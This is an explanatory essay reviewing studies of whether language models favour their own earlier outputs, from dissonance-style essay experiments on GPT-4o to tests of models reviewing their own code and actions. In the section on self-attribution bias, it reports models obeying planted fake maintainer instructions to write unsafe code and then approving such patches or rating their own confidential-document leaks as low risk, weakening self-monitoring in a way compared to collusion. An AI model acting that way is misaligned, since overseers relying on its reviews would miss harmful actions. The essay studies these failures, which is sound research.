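The effect of choice on people is less certain than the classic experiments suggest. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an essay experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote against their own view ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote a neutral essay. But stressing free choice in the instructions made no significant difference to their final attitudes.

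### Essays for and against Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried induced compliance on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it for an essay of about 600 words on the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, supposedly for a future study. They told the model it could "freely choose" whether to present him as a good or a bad leader, and added that they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other. In a control condition, the model wrote about the normal distribution (the bell curve).

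The next message introduced an "unrelated task" and told the model to give its true perceptions of Putin instead of relying on the previous task. The model then answered four questions on seven-point scales:

- how good a leader Putin is overall
- how positive or negative he is for Russia
- how effective his economic policies have been
- how visionary or short-sighted he is

The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so no answer could influence another. The model's words occasionally contradicted its number. For example, it might call Putin "slightly to somewhat bad", which corresponds to 2.5, and then give him 3.5. The researchers therefore combined the words and the number in the main analysis. They also merged the four answers into one score, where 0 is the average of all conversations in the study and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

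The first study had 50 conversations in each condition. The average score was 1.04 after an essay for Putin, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after an essay against him. The researchers reported the differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within the groups. Cohen's d was 2.16 between the pro-Putin essay and the control, 1.80 between the anti-Putin essay and the control, and 3.78 between the two Putin essays.

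For the second study, the researchers registered their plan in advance and collected 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half used the free-choice wording. In the other half, the prompt required one particular kind of essay and ended with a sentence beginning "I insist".

| Essay | Average score, no choice | Average score, free choice | d from control, no choice | d from control, free choice |
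|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 | – | – |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 | 1.37 | 1.83 |

The essays shifted the ratings under both wordings, and shifted them further when the prompt offered a choice. Measured from the matching control, the shift grew from 0.95 to 1.24 after a favourable essay (P < 0.001) and from 0.81 to 1.09 after a hostile one (P = 0.005).

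The effect looks weaker when the two hostile-essay conditions are compared directly. They differ by only 0.17, which was not significant in the numerical ratings alone. Lehr and colleagues explain that the free-choice wording slightly raised ratings of Putin whatever the essay was about. This partly hid the effect of free choice after hostile essays and exaggerated it after favourable ones, so the comparison with the controls is better.

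Giving the model a choice accounts for the smaller part of the result. The gap between the favourable and hostile conditions was 2.32 when the model had a choice and 1.76 when it had none, so about three-quarters of the gap appeared without choice. According to Harvard, the model rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher on the original scale after choosing to write for him than after choosing to write against him, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. If choice contributed a quarter of these gaps too, it added at most half a point to either rating gap.

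Lehr and colleagues describe the effect sizes as enormous by the standards of research on people. That comparison exaggerates the model's susceptibility, because d depends on the spread within each group. People differ widely in how much they like a politician, whereas the 150 conversations in a group all come from one model answering the same question, so their ratings are likely to vary much less. The same change in points would then produce a much larger d.

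The pattern also fits dissonance theory less well than the paper's title suggests. Lehr and colleagues changed "cognitive consistency" in the title to "cognitive dissonance" when they published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. If GPT-4o usually considers Putin a fairly bad leader, as the phrase "slightly to somewhat bad" suggests, a hostile essay conflicts with its view much less than a favourable one does. Dissonance theory would then predict a much smaller effect of choice after hostile essays, but the effect was almost the same for both (0.27 and 0.29). Self-perception theory fits this result more easily, as do explanations that don't involve a self.

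### Writing an essay and reading one

In both studies, the model wrote every essay about Putin itself, so the shift could come from having an essay in the conversation, regardless of who wrote it.

Lehr and colleagues called this possibility the "context window effect". They reasoned that text praising Putin makes further praise more likely, because the model predicts each word from what came before. They accept that this may explain the large shift in the no-choice conditions, which is unusual in research on people. They base their case for something more humanlike on the difference between the choice and no-choice conditions.

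*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins, Elson and Hussey, 2025) repeated the first study three times with the original prompts and added the missing condition, in which the user's message contained the essay instead of the model writing it. The first repeat used the chat interface, and the second used OpenAI's programming interface. The third put all the messages and the essay into a single monologue, tagged as either the model's or the user's. In every condition, the ratings shifted toward the position the essay argued for, even when the user had supplied all the text.

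The shift in both conditions is good evidence that a model doesn't have to write an essay to be swayed by it, but weaker evidence that writing it adds nothing. The two shifts may not be equal, and any effect of self-commitment would be the difference between them. Sycophancy towards the user who supplied the essay could also hide such a difference.

Cummins and colleagues argue that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, because all of it ends up in the same context. The text does all share one context, but that context includes labels for who said what, and those labels can matter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were much more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant turn. The same label may matter less for a 600-word essay than for a one-letter answer, because the essay gives the model plenty of material to judge by. Ni found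 no detectable difference when he credited a model's worked solutions to someone else.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated the model as a person. They point out that they had described its behaviour as mimicry and denied that it showed sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence, so the claim that authorship makes no difference is in dispute even for this one model and task.

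In a 1954 experiment by Irving Janis and Bert King, students who gave a talk from a prepared outline tended to change their opinions more than students who only heard it. A speaker has to think of examples and remembers the effort afterwards, whereas a model has no such memory beyond what is in its context.

### What the offer of a choice changes

Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, so their experiment doesn't test the effect of choice. Several possible explanations of that effect don't assume that the model has a stake in its own decisions.

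The model may have written better essays when it had a choice and then found them more persuasive. To test this, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 Putin essays from the second study on how good a leader the writer seemed to think Putin was, how favourably the essay portrayed him, how clear the writing was and how satisfying the argument would be. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, reports that Claude detected some small differences in quality. Controlling for the ratings barely reduced the effect of choice.

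That makes a large difference in quality an unlikely explanation. Still, four ratings can't capture everything in a 600-word essay. Two essays might be equally clear and favourable even though only one concedes that Putin's critics have a point about the economy. A researcher can remove this problem by putting essays the model wrote under orders into conversations that offered it a choice, and vice versa. If the ratings still depended on the wording of the request, differences between the essays could not be the reason.

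The request itself also stays in the conversation. Lehr and colleagues argue that a context window effect would be the same with or without a choice, but this holds only if the effect comes from the essay alone. Cummins and colleagues point out that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can have large effects on the output.

The offers produced a larger shift than the orders, which rules out the simplest version of this objection. If the model had only picked up positive or negative words from the prompts, the orders should have had more effect. The order to praise Putin calls for a "pro-Putin" essay and then specifies a "positive" one, whereas the offer of a choice mentions both sides and states that the researchers already have anti-Putin essays. Sycophancy also seems to predict a larger effect from the orders, because someone who insists on praise for Putin sounds more like an admirer than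 someone who is short of essays on one side.

A more promising explanation is that any reader would interpret the essay differently if they knew the writer had been ordered to write it. Suppose someone reads a transcript in which a writer agreed to praise Putin when free to criticise him, and has to guess how that writer will rate Putin. A favourable rating is a sensible guess, but less so if the writer was following an order. Learning this pattern would help a model trained to continue human writing, and the model could then apply it to a conversation in which the writer is "the assistant".

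Text prediction and Bem's theory therefore lead to the same expectation, because Bem thought that people judge themselves roughly as an observer would. Here the observer could be the model, predicting what the assistant in the transcript would say next. GPT-4o's training data also probably included accounts of the classic experiments. Lehr and colleagues say their free-choice instruction is typical of that research, so the model might have matched the set-up to those accounts and produced the textbook result. That could explain why its ratings show a clear effect of choice, while the ratings of people in 39 laboratories did not.

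Lehr and colleagues describe the effects as most likely "a kind of emergent mimicry" of people, and say the effects imply neither consciousness nor free will. They still conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a self, since a choice can matter only in relation to an agent who makes it. The model does need some way to track who chose what in order to respond to the wording. But a reader following a character in a novel needs this too, and doesn't become attached to the character's opinions.

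Choice is also a different variable from authorship. The model wrote the essay in both the choice and the no-choice conditions, so the comparison can't show whether it gives its own essay more weight than someone else's. To find out, a researcher could cross the two variables:

| | The writer had a choice | The writer followed an order |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the essay | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
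| Another author wrote the essay | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |

The model would rate Putin in all four conditions. If its ratings shifted more in condition 3 than in condition 4, it would be treating freely written essays as better evidence in general. If choice had a larger effect with its own essays than with another author's, that would be much closer to what the researchers mean by a self. A second model could also read the original transcripts with the ratings removed and predict the ratings. If its predictions showed the same effect of choice, an observer's reasoning would be enough to produce the effect.

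### Other leaders, other models and simulated people

The original team repeated the experiment with essays on the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. Harvard reports that these replications confirmed the result, so it is not specific to Putin. The second study used only one wording for each of its six conditions, so it can't show that other ways of offering a choice would have the same effect. Those wordings also differ in tone as well as in how much choice they give the model, so a stronger test would use dozens of paraphrases, including polite orders and brusque offers.

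Two attempts to simulate dissonance experiments with language models did not produce the human pattern by default. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) simulated the experiment in which participants are paid one or twenty dollars. The simulated participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups and were consistently lower than those of the human participants. The simulated participants acknowledged the dissonance in their written thoughts but did nothing to relieve it. When the researchers changed the prompts to let the simulated participants choose a way of relieving it, they were more inclined to stress what they had learned and how important the experiment was.

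*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) had a similar outcome. The researchers wrote separate decision rules for simulated people based on dissonance, self-perception and self-consistency, a theory that ties dissonance to a person's idea of who they are. A minimal version with none of these rules showed no attitude change in any condition.

These failures count against the idea that a model trained on human writing will reproduce dissonance effects whenever a scenario would produce them in people. They count less against the GPT-4o result, because the models here played invented people in a scripted situation, whereas GPT-4o answered as itself with its full essay in the conversation. The basic shift, which Cummins and colleagues also found, may require only a long one-sided text in context.

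*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* also points to a finding about people that researchers could test on models. When people affirm a value that is important to them, the usual attitude change shrinks or disappears. Researchers could insert such an exercise between the essay and the ratings, and use an unrelated exercise of the same length as a control. If the essay simply carries over into the ratings, there is no reason to expect the affirmation to reduce the shift more than the control does. If it did, simple carry-over would not be enough to explain the result, though the model could still be imitating human behaviour.

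Even a faithful rerun on the same model could give different numbers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave GPT-4o the same moral dilemma twice, nine days apart, and the share of "Yes" answers fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Lehr and colleagues noticed similar variation across days and accounts in their pilot studies. They therefore ran one conversation from every condition on the same account and the same day, to keep this variation from distorting comparisons within each study. It could still distort a comparison between their figures and someone else's, so a replication has to rerun all the conditions.

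In his interview with Dolan, Lehr asked whether the effect was specific to GPT-4o or would appear in other language models. GPT-4o's age is by itself a reason for caution, since Wang and Koch found that attributing a moral position to the model had a much weaker effect in newer models. Whatever the answer, a buyer who wants both a one-sided memo and an impartial rating can have the model produce the rating in a new context without the memo.

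## Judging one's own work more kindly

Suppose the buyer has the model write a short program that compares the two suppliers' delivery records, then asks whether the program is correct. Testing the program can show whether the model's answer is right, but no such test exists for a rating of Putin. Researchers who ask a model to review its own code can therefore find out whether its reviews become less accurate as well as kinder.

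Self-sycophancy is a language model's tendency to rate an action or answer more favourably when the conversation presents it as its own. Khullar and colleagues, who mostly call it self-attribution bias, tested for it in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They report testing ten models but name eleven. The newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025.

### The same patch in three places

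Each piece of work appeared in one of three formats. In the baseline, it was in a user turn of a new conversation, usually with no named author. In the previous-turn format, it was in an assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the work and rated it in one reply.

For the main test, the researchers used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects, and kept those that a weaker model had failed to solve. Each model wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. The benchmark's tests then showed whether the patch worked.

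The researchers used a statistic called the AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. Perfect ratings give 1, and random ratings give about 0.5.

The AUROC was 0.99 when the patches were in a user turn, 0.92 when they were in a previous assistant turn, and 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same turn. This means the ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in the user-turn baseline, about 8 in the previous-turn format, and about 11 in the same-turn format.

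AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would not have changed if the reviewer had added the same amount to every rating. It fell because failing patches gained more than working ones. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since working patches presumably scored near the top of the scale already. The cause matters little to the buyer, because either way the bias raises the ratings of broken programs most.

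Khullar and colleagues also tested judgements of risk. They planted fake instructions from the project's maintainer in code comments, calling for something unsafe, such as database queries that let an attacker insert commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked it how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. The importance of that ratio depends on the starting rate, since a fivefold rise could mean going from 2 to 10 per cent or from 15 to 75.

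The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do in the test of risky code. The bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases, but not consistently. They suggest that in those cases the longer reasoning may have made the exchange as a whole less like the model's own output.

### Who rated whose code

To test whether the bias depends on the model having written the patch, researchers also need ratings of other authors' patches placed in the assistant turn. Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for these ratings, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 for ratings of a model's own patches.

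It isn't clear which models these figures compare. In the text, the researchers name Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer. According to the figure caption, GPT-5 wrote all the code, and the reviewer was GPT-5 in one condition and Claude Sonnet 4 in the other. GPT-5 may be a worse judge of code than Claude if the caption is right, or Claude's own patches may be harder to judge than another author's if the text is right. The drop from 0.99 in the user turn to 0.92 and 0.89 in the assistant turn doesn't have this problem, because the same model rates the same patches.

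Better evidence comes from a grid that pairs each reviewer with patches by different models, including its own. Each cell shows how much the average rating rose when the patches moved from a user turn to a previous assistant turn. The high values were mostly on the diagonal, where reviewer and author are the same model. This is the interaction from the five-condition design, in which being in the assistant turn raises a patch's rating mainly if the reviewer wrote it. A reviewer that inflated everything in its own turn would instead have high values across its whole row, and an author whose patches were easy to overrate would have them down its whole column.

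However, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers told reviewers in the cross-model tests that a different model had produced the work. If they said this when the patch was in the assistant turn, the statement contradicted the layout of the conversation. The smaller bias towards other models' patches might then come from the statement rather than from who wrote the code. Repeating the tests without the statement would show whether it does.

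The interaction matters to anyone who tests a reviewer before relying on it. Developers often test with a fixed set of examples with known faults, because the same set works for every model. The model under test wrote none of these examples, so asking it a follow-up question about work in its own turn may seem as reliable as starting a new conversation. The developer then chooses a cut-off, such as approving any patch rated 8 or higher, and has the model review its own patches. The faulty ones score higher than similar ones did in the test, so the model approves more of them than the developer expected.

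Khullar and colleagues compare this leniency to collusion, in which copies of a model would deliberately cover for one another. A developer could see much the same result even if no model had planned it.

### Risky clicks and leaked documents

Some models were also lenient towards actions they had not produced. In one test, models rated the risk of actions on a computer, such as responding to a phishing email or a malware pop-up. Every model rated the same 200 scenarios, so no model had generated the action it was rating. Models still gave some actions lower risk ratings when the conversation presented the actions as their own.

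Placement seems to have been enough here, perhaps because a click on a link looks the same whoever made it, whereas a patch contains hundreds of tokens that may or may not resemble the reviewer's own writing. Researchers could test this guess by having models rate short, standard patches that any model might have written.

The largest changes came from a simulation in which the model handled a company's email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. The opposite change was five to ten times less common.

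Two features of the computer-use tests may exaggerate the bias. In the baseline, models judged an action they might take, while in the other formats they judged one they had already taken. A click may reasonably seem less risky if nothing bad has followed it. The researchers also left out cases in which some models refused to accept that they had done something harmful. This may have removed trials in which the models were especially unwilling to excuse the action.

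A test with essays on ethical questions had a different result. Seven of the ten models rated the essays, which they had not written, as more harmful on average when the essays appeared as their own work. The increase was 2.4 points for Gemma 3 27B, while the largest shift towards leniency was 0.7 points, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Khullar and colleagues write that lenient shifts were more common than critical ones, which could be true of individual ratings but isn't true of these averages. A model may therefore judge a text more harshly when it appears in the model's own turn, at least if someone else wrote it.

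### Telling a model who wrote something

The researchers also tested whether just telling a model that it wrote something makes it judge the work more kindly. They showed models the same insecure patches and said that the model had written them, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A model's average ratings in the three cases were typically within half a point of one another.

This seems to conflict with the latitude experiment. When Kumaran and colleagues told a model that its visible first answer came from another model, it was no longer reluctant to change the answer. In the other study, a statement about authorship had almost no effect.

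However, the statements about authorship appeared in different kinds of conversation. In the code study, every patch with a stated author was in a user turn, so no assistant turn suggested that the model had written it. In the latitude study, the answer apparently stayed in the assistant turn, which suggested that the model had written it, contrary to the statement.

| Stated author | Work in a user turn | Work in an assistant turn |
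|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Ratings hardly change (Khullar and colleagues) | Reluctance to switch (Kumaran and colleagues) |
| Another model | Ratings hardly change (Khullar and colleagues) | No extra reluctance to switch (Kumaran and colleagues) |

The results are compatible if the bias appears only when the work is in an assistant turn and nothing in the conversation attributes it to someone else. Saying that someone else wrote the work could then remove the bias, but saying that the model wrote it would not be enough to create the bias.

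This can't be a general rule, because in the experiments by Wang and Koch and in *Who Flips?*, merely stating that a view was the model's own gave it extra weight. Statements of authorship may affect ratings of code less because a reviewer can inspect code but not a bare letter. The latitude prompt's remark that the other model's accuracy was unknown may also have contributed.

A direct test would leave a model's own patch in the assistant turn and follow it with a message crediting another model. If the rating returned to baseline, the explanation based on placement would look right. If it stayed high, the difference between judging code and keeping a letter would be the more likely explanation. The two studies don't contradict each other, but they don't establish why their results differ.

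### Errors that a model leaves alone

A model might overlook a mistake in its own work that it would recognise elsewhere. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting the same error in two places. In the external condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1, and the model replied. In the internal condition, the user asked only the question, and the model continued a reply that already began with the wrong answer.

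Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion of its accuracy that a model loses when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On 1,313 school mathematics problems, 14 open models without special training in reasoning reached the right final answer despite an error 88.1 per cent of the time on average when the error was the user's, and 18.3 per cent when it was in their own reply. Those averages give a blind spot (the proportional drop in accuracy) of 1 − 18.3 / 88.1, or about 79 per cent. The average blind spot across models and three sets of problems, which ranged from trivial to difficult, was 64.5 per cent.

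Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller average blind spot, at 41.4 per cent. But on the trivial questions, it reached the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time when the error was the user's and only 42.7 per cent when the error was in its own reply.

A reply that already contains "The answer is 3" looks finished, so a model can end it there, but when the same words come from the user, the model has to produce a reply. Some of the gap may reflect this difference between stopping and answering, so the figures don't necessarily mean that models are biased toward their own errors. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the text's position, and makes no claim about authorship.

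The errors were also planted, so the blind spot comes from placing text the model did not write in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues found that placement had little effect on ratings of other models' code, but they explicitly asked their reviewers for a rating. A model may well spot a planted error in its own turn once someone asks it to check.

The effect of the word "Wait" supports this. When Tsui appended it to the planted error and had the model continue from there, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 per cent. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. None of these words identifies the error, so the models must already have been able to find it in many cases. The words do suggest that something is wrong, though, so a fair test would also add "Wait" to correct answers and measure how often models then abandon them.

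Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Several collections of training conversations for ordinary assistants contain very few replies that stop and reconsider, while examples from reasoning models often contain many. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76.0 per cent. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did better when the error was in their own reply.

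That seems to conflict with the finding that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias. But only in the study of that bias did models judge finished work, and a model that has learned to correct itself while solving a problem may not have learned to judge the result fairly.

Tsui also compared the internal states of two small models in the two conditions and calculated the average difference for each model, as Armstrong did with inserted answers. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's state towards the external condition raised its accuracy on the school problems from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent, while a random shift of the same size left it at 1.9. Accuracy was 65.2 per cent when the error really was in the user's message.

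The difference between the conditions therefore affects whether the model corrects itself, although it may represent the text's position as well as the speaker. "Wait" hardly moved the model's state in this direction, so it probably works in a different way.

The results were much weaker for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui showed three small models their own wrong answers in a user message, they reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases. Many of the remaining errors may have come from a lack of knowledge, which a new conversation can't fix. The successes could partly come from having a second attempt, because no comparison condition asked the model to look again at the error in its own turn.

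In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), presenting a model's claim as someone else's led to more correction than telling the model to distrust itself or repeating the claim within the model's own text. The experiment had only 30 cases per setting. The method also helped less with models that already caught most errors, and it requires something else to find the faulty step first.

### A review in a new conversation

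If a model is lenient because the work appears in an assistant turn, moving the work to a fresh context should improve the review. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than the models in the study of self-attribution bias. The model reviewed 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

Song compared four kinds of review. Precision is the percentage of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the percentage of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines them into one score, which is high only when both are high.

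| Where the review took place | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | The work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Original conversation | The full history | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New conversation | The work and the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Original conversation, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

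When the reviewer saw only the work in a new conversation, its review was clearly better than a second review in the original conversation (P = 0.004). It was only slightly better than a single review in the original conversation, and that difference was not significant (P = 0.26). When the reviewer in the new conversation also saw the original request, its review scored lower on average than a single review in the original conversation. These results suggest that leaving the original conversation is not enough to improve a review.

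The first version of the paper reported a significant advantage over all three alternatives. Song later found that, in one of the three runs of single reviews in the original conversation, 92 per cent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results. Song excluded that run because he or she could not confirm that the findings were unedited model output. The advantage over a single review would still have been significant with the run included.

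The model also wrote its reviews in different languages, Korean in the original conversations and English in the new ones. Using English may have helped the model reason, but may also have lowered the scores, because the scoring method compared its findings with descriptions in Korean.

This experiment might also miss self-attribution bias because Claude generated the errors deliberately, so they may not resemble the mistakes it makes when it is trying to get something right. If the bias is strongest for a model's genuine work, a fresh context should matter most for catching those genuine mistakes.

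Repeating these tests on current models would be useful. Tsui's internal condition won't work on the newest Claude models, which reject unfinished assistant messages, but the previous-turn format should still work. The model under test should generate new work each time, because reusing patches from an older model could hide the bias.

### From reviewing work to explaining a choice

These studies measured how models rate and correct work such as patches. Unlike most patches, an explanation can argue for its own approval, as the three paragraphs recommending Aldern do. If the buyer asks how good the recommendation was, the model might rate it highly because of the reasons themselves or because they appear in the assistant turn.

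The finding about origin suggests that experiments on explanations could miss self-commitment if they use only prefilled rationales from another author, because placement may matter mainly for text the model has written itself. Ni avoided this problem by replaying the model's own solutions, but he measured whether the model kept its answer, and the answer could stay the same even if the model rated its solution more highly.

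For the same reason, a lenient rating does not show that an explanation binds the model. The model might rate its case for Aldern 9 out of 10 instead of 7 and still choose Brook after the missed deliveries. The studies of planted errors resemble this situation even less, because the answer 3 was wrong from the start, while the case for Aldern may have been sound when the model wrote it and become outdated a month later.

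Researchers could connect the two kinds of result by making two copies of the conversation up to and including the news of missed deliveries. The buyer would then ask the model to rate its earlier explanation in one copy and to choose a supplier in the other. Researchers would repeat both tests with the explanation in a colleague's memo instead of the assistant turn. If the model rated the explanation higher when it was in the assistant turn but its choices stayed the same, it would be judging its own reasons more leniently without being bound by them.

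## When keeping to one's own explanation is reasonable

A model that still recommends Aldern after the missed deliveries may be right to do so. The argument that it is wrong rests on two premises, both of which hold in some cases and fail in others. The first is that the model's explanation contains nothing about the suppliers that isn't already in the buyer's files. The second is that a choice should change only when the evidence changes. If both are true, the model makes a mistake when it favors Aldern more strongly with its explanation in context than without it.

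### What an earlier answer can add

An explanation sometimes contains evidence of its own, but not always. The single letter in the latitude experiment gave the model no new evidence, yet seeing it made the model overconfident compared with an ideal Bayesian observer. A reason composed after a chance pick, as in Shkolnikov's cases of deferred commitment, also gives no information about which option is better.

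A model has more reason to keep to an explanation that took several steps to work out. Suppose it calculated what each supplier would cost over a year, including the cost of late deliveries. Random sampling affects every line of that calculation, so one attempt may contain a mistake that another doesn't. If the written explanation is correct, it preserves a calculation the model might not get right again.

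*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows that combining a model's separate attempts at a problem can make its answers much more accurate. PaLM-540B, a Google model, solved 56.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when it always chose the most likely token. It solved 74.4 per cent when the researchers sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. They suggest that correct solutions tend to end in the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to end in different answers.

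Counting votes worked at least as well as weighting each solution by the probability the model, PaLM, gave it. The researchers concluded that the model could not reliably tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones. PaLM is long out of date, but if current models share this weakness, a buyer would learn more from several fresh attempts than from asking the model to reread its first one.

An explanation can also be the only surviving record of the evidence. In *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, Christensen (2000) gives the example of his belief that India has more people than the United States. He can't remember how he learned this, but he has good reason to think he learned it reliably, so if he dropped the belief he would lose what he had learned. A model is in a similar position when a developer condenses a long conversation into a summary that keeps the case for Aldern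 and omits the delivery files. By contrast, someone who decides on a whim that an unborn child is a girl has no reason to go on believing it.

### How much weight it deserves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that either supplier is equally likely to be the cheaper one before the model reads the file, and that the model picks the right one 70 per cent of the time. It picked Aldern last week. Today it tries again without seeing that answer. How much should last week's answer affect its conclusion?

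That depends on where the errors come from. If they come only from sampling, every attempt at every file has a separate 70 per cent chance of being right. When two attempts agree, the probability that they are right is

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84

At the other extreme, the model might always get the same 70 per cent of files right and the same 30 per cent wrong. A second attempt would then repeat the first, so the earlier answer would add no information. The table also includes a case halfway between, in which sampling affects the answer for half of the files.

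| Source of the errors | Today's answer is right if the two attempts agree | Today's answer is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, for every file | 84% | 50% |
| Sampling for half of the files, fixed errors for the rest | 75% | 50% |
| Fixed errors, for every file | 70% | They never disagree |

If today's attempt points to Brook, last week's answer should therefore lower the model's confidence in Brook from 70 to 50 per cent. In log-odds, that is a shift of 0.85 towards Aldern. When the errors are independent, an answer with accuracy r deserves a weight of

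ln[r / (1 − r)]

This is zero for an answer no better than chance and 1.39 for one that is right 80 per cent of the time.

An earlier answer can deserve more weight than a new one. Suppose last week's full calculation gave Aldern and was 80 per cent reliable, while today's quick answer is Brook and is only 60 per cent reliable. The log odds favour Aldern by 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, a probability of 0.73, so the model should keep Aldern.

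Suppose the missed deliveries are three times as likely if Aldern is the more expensive supplier overall as they are if it is the cheaper one. The news then subtracts ln 3, or 1.10, from the log-odds that Aldern is cheaper, and the probability falls to 0.47. A model that stayed at 0.73 would be ignoring the news. The calculation may deserve even less weight if it relied on delivery figures that the news has shown to be wrong, because its 80 per cent reliability depends on those figures being sound.

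### The same words from another source

The formula for the weight doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. Kumaran and colleagues used the same reasoning to calculate how far an adviser's answer should move a model, and it applies equally when the answer comes from the model's own earlier attempt. If a colleague had written the same three paragraphs, they should get the same weight, provided the colleague was equally reliable and made errors that overlapped with the model's to the same extent.

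Christensen defends a general version of this, which he calls the Principle of Epistemic Impartiality. Under this principle, a person deciding what to believe shouldn't give an opinion special status just because it is their own. He imagines a machine that finds a proposition about fish on which he and someone else disagree, and replaces his belief with theirs. He doesn't know in advance which belief will change. He should use the machine if the other person is better informed, but not if they are worse informed. If they are equally well informed, he sees no reason either way, so the fact that a belief was already his is no reason to keep it.

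Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* extends this to a person's past and future selves. In one case, a teletransporter destroys a traveller and creates two exact copies of her. Philosophers dispute whether either copy is the same person, but Hedden argues that we can say what each copy should believe without settling that, as long as we know what evidence it has. Such cases are routine for language models, since researchers copy one conversation into several branches and applications switch models partway through. On Hedden's view, we can say how far a model should trust the case for Aldern without deciding whether "the same" model is continuing.

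A shift towards an earlier answer is therefore not enough to show bias. The placement effect is a better test because it measures whether the same words have more influence when they appear as the model's own. But the comparison is fair only if both sources are equally reliable and equally independent of the model's current judgement. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, agreement from an equally reliable colleague who makes unrelated mistakes would raise its confidence to 84 per cent. Agreement with its own earlier answer would raise it only to 75 per cent if half of its errors carried over from one answer to the next. To make the sources comparable, researchers could attribute the memo to a separate run of the same model working from the same file.

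Research on people also suggests that a second guess from the same person helps, but less than a guess from someone else. Steegen et al. (2014) describe an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people answered eight general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly had to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. Zwaan (2014) reports that Steegen and colleagues' replication confirmed the benefit of averaging but gave mixed results on the delay. According to *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021), averaging one person's guesses helps less than averaging guesses from different people.

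Some philosophers think rational beliefs must fit together over time. *Don't Stop Believing* describes the traditional Bayesian view that people should keep their certainties and update on new evidence. One argument for this view is that people who break the rule can accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* recounts Christensen's reply that groups whose members disagree also face bad consequences, yet people are not generally required to match one another's beliefs.

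Even under the traditional rule, the model has little justification for ignoring the missed deliveries. If it was 80 per cent sure of Aldern beforehand, and missed deliveries are three times as likely if Aldern is the wrong choice, the rule requires it to lower its confidence to 57 per cent.

### Promises and factual claims

Changing a choice can do practical harm, and the premise that a choice should change only when the evidence changes doesn't account for this. Christensen mentions someone escaping a burning building, for whom stopping to reconsider the route could be very dangerous. The danger is a good reason to keep going, but it doesn't make the route any more likely to be right.

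The buyer might have a similar reason to stay with Aldern. If switching to Brook would save £2,000 but cancelling the existing order would cost £5,000, the model should recommend keeping the order. It should still tell the buyer that Brook now looks like the better supplier, because the cancellation fee doesn't justify claiming that Aldern is better.

Stated policies are also worth keeping because people plan around them. Suppose the model has told the buyer that it will ask before placing any order above £10,000, and later judges that a £12,000 order is so routine that asking is unnecessary. It should ask anyway, because the buyer may have relied on that statement and stopped checking orders. The model can make the statement true by acting on it, which it cannot do with the claim that Aldern delivers on time.

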